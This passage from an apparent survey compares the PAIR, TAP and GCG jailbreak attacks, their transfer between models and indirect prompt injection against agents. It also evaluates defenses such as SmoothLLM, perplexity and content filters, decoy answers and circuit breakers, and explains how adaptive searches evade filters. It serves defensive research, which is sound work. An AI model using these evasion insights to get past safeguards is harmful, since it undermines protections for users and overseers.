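TAP outperformed PAIR in its original evaluation, but not in every later one. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based mainly on California law, and tried ten kinds of prompt on Gemini and GPT models. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. PAIR was the most effective attack, ahead of TAP, and remained so when they repeated the scoring with three other judges. Its lead may depend on their settings. The results are also average harm scores rather than success rates, so a score of 4.5 out of 5 does not mean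 that 90% of the attacks worked.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted TAP to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping that the agent will carry them out. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated settings such as banking and office work. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

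With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, TAP succeeded in 4.5% of trials when it wrote a separate injection for each combination, and in 4.7% when it searched for wording that would work across many tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both rates were about 45%. The GPT-5 rates are averages over repeated trials. Over four independent searches, TAP succeeded at least once on about 14% of the combinations with separate injections and on 30% with general ones. These figures measure whether an agent follows instructions injected by a third party, not whether a model will answer a forbidden question.

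The program's verdicts also make it possible to test TAP's judge without relying on anyone's opinion. The judge, GPT-5-mini, identified every successful attack, but only 29% of the attacks it labeled successful against GPT-5 had actually worked. Its overall accuracy was still 86%, because most attacks failed and it usually labeled those correctly. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate overall and still greatly overstate the success rate on a robust target.

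### Transfer

An attacker can also search for a jailbreak on one model and send it to another. Mehrotra and colleagues tested how many successful prompts still worked on a new target:

| Method and original target | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, GPT-4 Turbo | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 Turbo | 18 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
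| TAP, Vicuna | 7 of 49 | 20 of 49 | 4 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 of 47 | 10 of 47 | 2 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| GCG, Vicuna | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

These counts are somewhat generous, because the researchers asked the GPT-4 judge ten times about each prompt and accepted a single "yes".

Chao and colleagues report transfer as percentages, which can be converted into counts using their success rates. Of PAIR's 48 jailbreaks for GPT-4, 34 worked on Vicuna, 31 on GPT-3.5 and 21 on Gemini Pro, but only one on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. Of its 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna, 24 worked on GPT-4.

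PAIR's prompts found on GPT-4 Turbo transferred more often than TAP's, both to GPT-4 (82% compared with 57%) and to Claude 3 Opus (32% compared with 14%). Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may solve only the requests that are easy on any model. The results for prompts found on Vicuna support this explanation. Both methods solved nearly every request on Vicuna, so neither method's prompts came from an easier set of requests, and PAIR's advantage largely disappeared. Its prompts transferred about as often as TAP's to GPT-4 and much less often to GPT-4o. A fairer test would compare only the requests that both methods had solved.

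Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer because they are readable. Prompts that work through meaning, they argue, exploit weaknesses that many models share because they learned from similar data. GCG's failures in the table fit this explanation. But in the PAIR paper, GCG's suffixes transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 slightly more often than PAIR's prompts did (57% compared with 52%), so a prompt need not be readable to transfer. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later updates blocked GCG's suffixes. If so, the advantage of readable prompts may be that they are harder to block.

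Some apparent transfers may also occur because the new target would have answered the plain request anyway. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small version of Vicuna answered 24% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, even by their strict Qwen3 test. Neither transfer table includes a control that sends the plain request to each new target, which would show how many of the transferred prompts were unnecessary.

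Attacks that work on one model do not always work on another. None of the 235 TAP and PAIR prompts that Mehrotra and colleagues sent to Llama 2 worked. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG injections written for Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even models from the same company can have different weaknesses. In Franco's tests with requests about developing software exploits, TAP and the persuasive rewrite together succeeded on 21.9% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and on none against either Fable model.

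## Defenses tested against PAIR and TAP

A developer can defend a model by adding a safeguard around it, such as a filter that screens every prompt, or by changing the model itself. Researchers test such defenses in two ways. In a static test, they run the attack without the defense and then send the resulting prompts to the protected system. In an adaptive test, they run the attack against the protected system from the start, so it can adjust its prompts when the defense blocks them.

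The static test is much easier for a defense to pass. PAIR and TAP stop at their first success, so a static test usually tries only one prompt per request. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the prompts that would otherwise work. In a static test, the success rate falls to a fifth of what it was. But if the filter's mistakes are independent, an attacker who keeps searching until ten such prompts have reached the filter will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker who also works out what triggers the filter should do better still. A low success rate in a static test therefore shows only that the defense stops those particular prompts.

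### SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter

Two early defenses work well against GCG because its suffixes are fragile and look like gibberish. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%. All four of them are also authors of PAIR, and they submitted this paper a week earlier. Their defense has three steps:

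1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each copy.
2. Send every copy to the target model, and let a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

The vote magnifies differences in how well prompts survive the random changes. With ten copies, a jailbreak gets through only if at least six of the replies are jailbreaks. This happens about 5% of the time if each changed copy has a 30% chance of still working, and about 97% of the time if each has an 80% chance. A GCG suffix rarely survives the changes, but a model can often still understand a story or an argument with typos in it.

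The perplexity filter blocks improbable text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, a language model computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. GCG's suffixes have a very high perplexity, but PAIR's and TAP's prompts do not, because a language model wrote them by picking tokens that were probable in context. Another language model will usually assign those tokens a high probability too.

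Chao and colleagues tested both defenses statically. For SmoothLLM, they used ten copies of each prompt and changed 10% of the characters in each copy. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain JailbreakBench requests, so all of those would pass.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | none | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
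| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR | perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| GCG | none | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, while the perplexity filter made little difference on either. On GPT-3.5, however, the filter stopped two-thirds of the PAIR prompts, although the same attacker model wrote the prompts for all three targets. Perhaps the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 contained stranger text. The two papers also report different effects for SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 5 in the table above and by a factor of 29 according to Robey and colleagues.

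SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by N, and its random changes also damage harmless prompts. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character-level changes as giving only moderate protection against PAIR, with an unfavorable trade-off in normal performance, and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

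Robey and colleagues call adaptive attacks the "gold standard" for evaluating robustness, but the one they ran against SmoothLLM was a version of GCG, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. An adaptive test with PAIR would be simpler to set up, since PAIR needs only prompts and replies and could treat SmoothLLM and the model behind it as a single target. It might well score higher than 39% on Vicuna, because the attacker could keep only the prompts that still work with typos.

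### Filters that read prompts and replies

A filter can also judge text by its meaning. Mehrotra and colleagues put Llama Guard between the target model and the attacker. When Llama Guard classified a reply as unsafe, the attacker received a standard refusal instead. TAP and PAIR ran against this protected system, so the test was adaptive, although neither attack had special knowledge of the filter. The table compares the results with those for the unprotected models.

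| Target | TAP's success rate | PAIR's success rate | PAIR's mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% → 100% | 94% → 72% | 14.7 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% → 0% | 0% → 4% | 60.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% → 84% | 60% → 39% | 39.6 → 14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% → 80% | 44% → 22% | 47.1 → 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 96% | 78% → 76% | 40.3 → 40.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% → 44% | 24% → 48% | 55.0 → 50.8 |

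Llama Guard barely reduced TAP's success rate. The six-point drop on GPT-4 was a difference of three requests out of 50, and TAP's rate rose slightly on two of the other models. A filter that only replaces answers with refusals should not help an attacker, so increases like these are probably due to chance. PAIR's rate on Claude 3 Opus doubled with the filter, a difference of 12 requests, which suggests that results can vary a lot between runs.

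Much of PAIR's drop in success rate on GPT-4, from 60% to 39%, may come from a smaller query budget and not from Llama Guard. This could explain why the filter seems to have hurt PAIR more than TAP. On Llama 2, PAIR averaged only 15.7 queries even though 96% of its searches failed, so a failed search must have ended after about 16 queries, compared with 60 without the filter. The averages for Vicuna, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fit the same lower limit. On GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, where PAIR clearly had a larger budget, its success rate fell little or not at all.

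The judge in this test was GPT-4, which matters because the same model should not be both filter and judge. The main results of the PAIR paper count a reply as a success if Llama Guard labels it unsafe. If the same copy of Llama Guard were also the output filter, it would block every such reply, and the measured success rate would be zero no matter how many harmful answers it missed.

In a later study, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged filters much more favorably. They collected 417 harmful requests, attacked seven models with methods including PAIR and TAP, and checked the prompts and replies with six filters. Their pass rate is the share of cases in which a filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. The table gives pass rates for five of the filters on two of the models, and how often each filter flagged harmless requests.

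| Filter | PAIR, Vicuna | TAP, Vicuna | PAIR, GPT-4o | TAP, GPT-4o | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 37% | 34% | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 10% | 48% | 28% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 44% | 58% | 49% | 63% | 6% |
| OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 6% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

(The 29% for PromptGuard must be an error, because the same study reports that it flagged 99% of those prompts before they reached the model.)

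A defense's pass rate means little without its false alarm rate. PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so a chatbot behind it would answer nothing. The o3 model, a more realistic option, let through at most 9% of PAIR's attacks and 2% of TAP's on any of the seven models, but it flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds and a cent per case. The false alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as the history of bomb technology.

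Some prompts that passed the filter also failed to jailbreak the model, which refused them or answered harmlessly. On Llama 3.1, PAIR had a 29% pass rate with OpenAI's moderation API, but it had jailbroken the model on only 16% of requests. The share of requests that got a harmful answer past the filter is therefore at most 16%.

The more serious limitation is that this was apparently a static test, with the filters checking prompts and replies after the attacks had finished. Xin and colleagues say that the filters were best at catching attacks not designed to evade them. Against Vicuna with Llama Guard, TAP had a pass rate of 10% in this test, but it succeeded on every request when it ran against Llama Guard in the earlier study. Mehrotra and colleagues filtered only the replies in that study. But even on replies alone, Llama Guard flagged 70% of TAP's results on Vicuna in the static test,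 so the earlier 100% success rate is hard to explain unless TAP's search can produce attacks that evade the filter. On GPT-4o, the reply check flagged only 21%, so most of the protection came from checking the prompt, which the TAP paper did not try.

Many filters output a probability of harm, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) measures how many harmless requests a classifier would refuse if its threshold were low enough to stop every jailbreak. The harmless requests come from AlpacaEval, a standard set of everyday instructions. One classifier missed only 1 of 321 static attacks, but it rated that one as completely harmless, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also have blocked every harmless request. The paper also tested PAIR and other attacks that search for prompts, and every defense in the comparison failed against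 at least one attack.

### Decoy answers

A refusal tells the attacker to keep trying. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, measured this by looking at PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Only 12% of them had succeeded at the first step and 36% by the third, but 80% had succeeded by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. PAIR's standard limit of three rounds would have missed nearly two-thirds of these successes. Repeated guessing would normally produce fewer new successes at each step, so the late jump is some evidence that PAIR learned from the filter's refusals. (The figures leave out the attacks that never succeeded, so they don't show how often PAIR beats the filter.)

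Their defense, ProAct, removes this signal by giving the attacker a fake success. One model checks whether the target has refused. If it has, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks harmful, such as an encoded string that supposedly contains instructions but decodes to nothing useful. A third model sends the reply back for revision if it isn't convincing. The attacker's judge then accepts the decoy, and the search stops with a worthless answer.

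Zhao and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP against six models, with and without the ProAct defense, on requests from four collections. On JailbreakBench, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 45% to 1% and TAP's from 68% to 9%. With ProAct, PAIR's success rate never exceeded 4% on any model or collection, and TAP's never exceeded 21%. On one of the collections, between 73% and 88% of the successful defenses against these two attacks worked because a decoy fooled the attacker's judge.

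The test favored ProAct because GPT-4.1 mini both checked its decoys and served as the attacker's judge, so ProAct could refine the decoys against the same model that would judge them in the attack. A stronger judge may not help the attacker much, though. When GPT-5 rated a sample of decoys from 1 to 5 for how fully they complied with the harmful request, the average was 4.52, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1 mini.

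An attacker who knows about the decoys is a bigger problem, and Zhao and colleagues did not test ProAct against one. Such an attacker could try to decode the answer or keep searching after the first apparent success. PAIR and TAP stop there only because they are programmed to. ProAct also does nothing if the target complies with the request. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads its request over a conversation, still succeeded up to 80% of the time.

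ProAct did not change two models' scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. But ordinary instructions seldom trigger a refusal, so IFEval is a weak test of how ProAct affects borderline requests. If the target model wrongly refuses a harmless question, ProAct may give the user a convincing fake answer, which could be worse than a refusal.

### Changing the model itself

Adversarial training shows a model attacks during training and teaches it to refuse them, but the protection may not extend to other attacks. R2D2, a version of the small open model Mistral 7B, was trained against GCG. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared R2D2 with an ordinary Mistral model and with their own method. They used PAIR and a variant of TAP that transfers prompts found on another model, so the TAP prompts were not adapted to the models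 being tested.

| Model | PAIR | Transferred TAP prompts | GCG | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 69.5% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training (R2D2) | 59.9% | 68.7% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 23.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 18.7% | 17.4% | 44.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

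R2D2 resisted GCG well, but PAIR still succeeded on 60% of requests. R2D2 also scored lower than the ordinary model on MT-Bench, a test of how well models handle conversations (6.0 compared with 7.6 out of 10).

Circuit breakers aim at the answer and not at the attack. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and these representations change as it begins to write something harmful. The training compares the new model's representations with those of the original model, using two kinds of text. On harmful text, it penalizes similarity:

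harmful loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new representations)

On harmless text, it penalizes any distance between the two. The new model therefore behaves normally most of the time, but its output tends to break down when it starts to produce a harmful answer. In principle, this happens whether a GCG suffix or a PAIR story prompted the answer.

The results partly support this idea, since circuit breakers cut PAIR's success rate by about two-thirds on Mistral and by 60% on Llama 3. PAIR was still the most successful of the three attacks against both protected models. Mistral was also easy to improve, because without circuit breakers it complied with most harmful requests even when no attack was used. With circuit breakers, both models wrongly refused more requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from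 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the unchanged model's internal representations to stop the answer if any token looks harmful. On Mistral, the classifier reduced the success rate of the transferred TAP prompts from 85.8% to about 26% and wrongly refused 3.6% of ordinary requests. The researchers point out that their attackers did not know about the classifier or try to evade it. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) defeated circuit breakers with a stronger white-box attack and suggested that their robustness may be overestimated too.

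Google DeepMind has also worked to protect its Gemini models from indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack for which Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company tests the models' robustness. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that one can solve and move on from.
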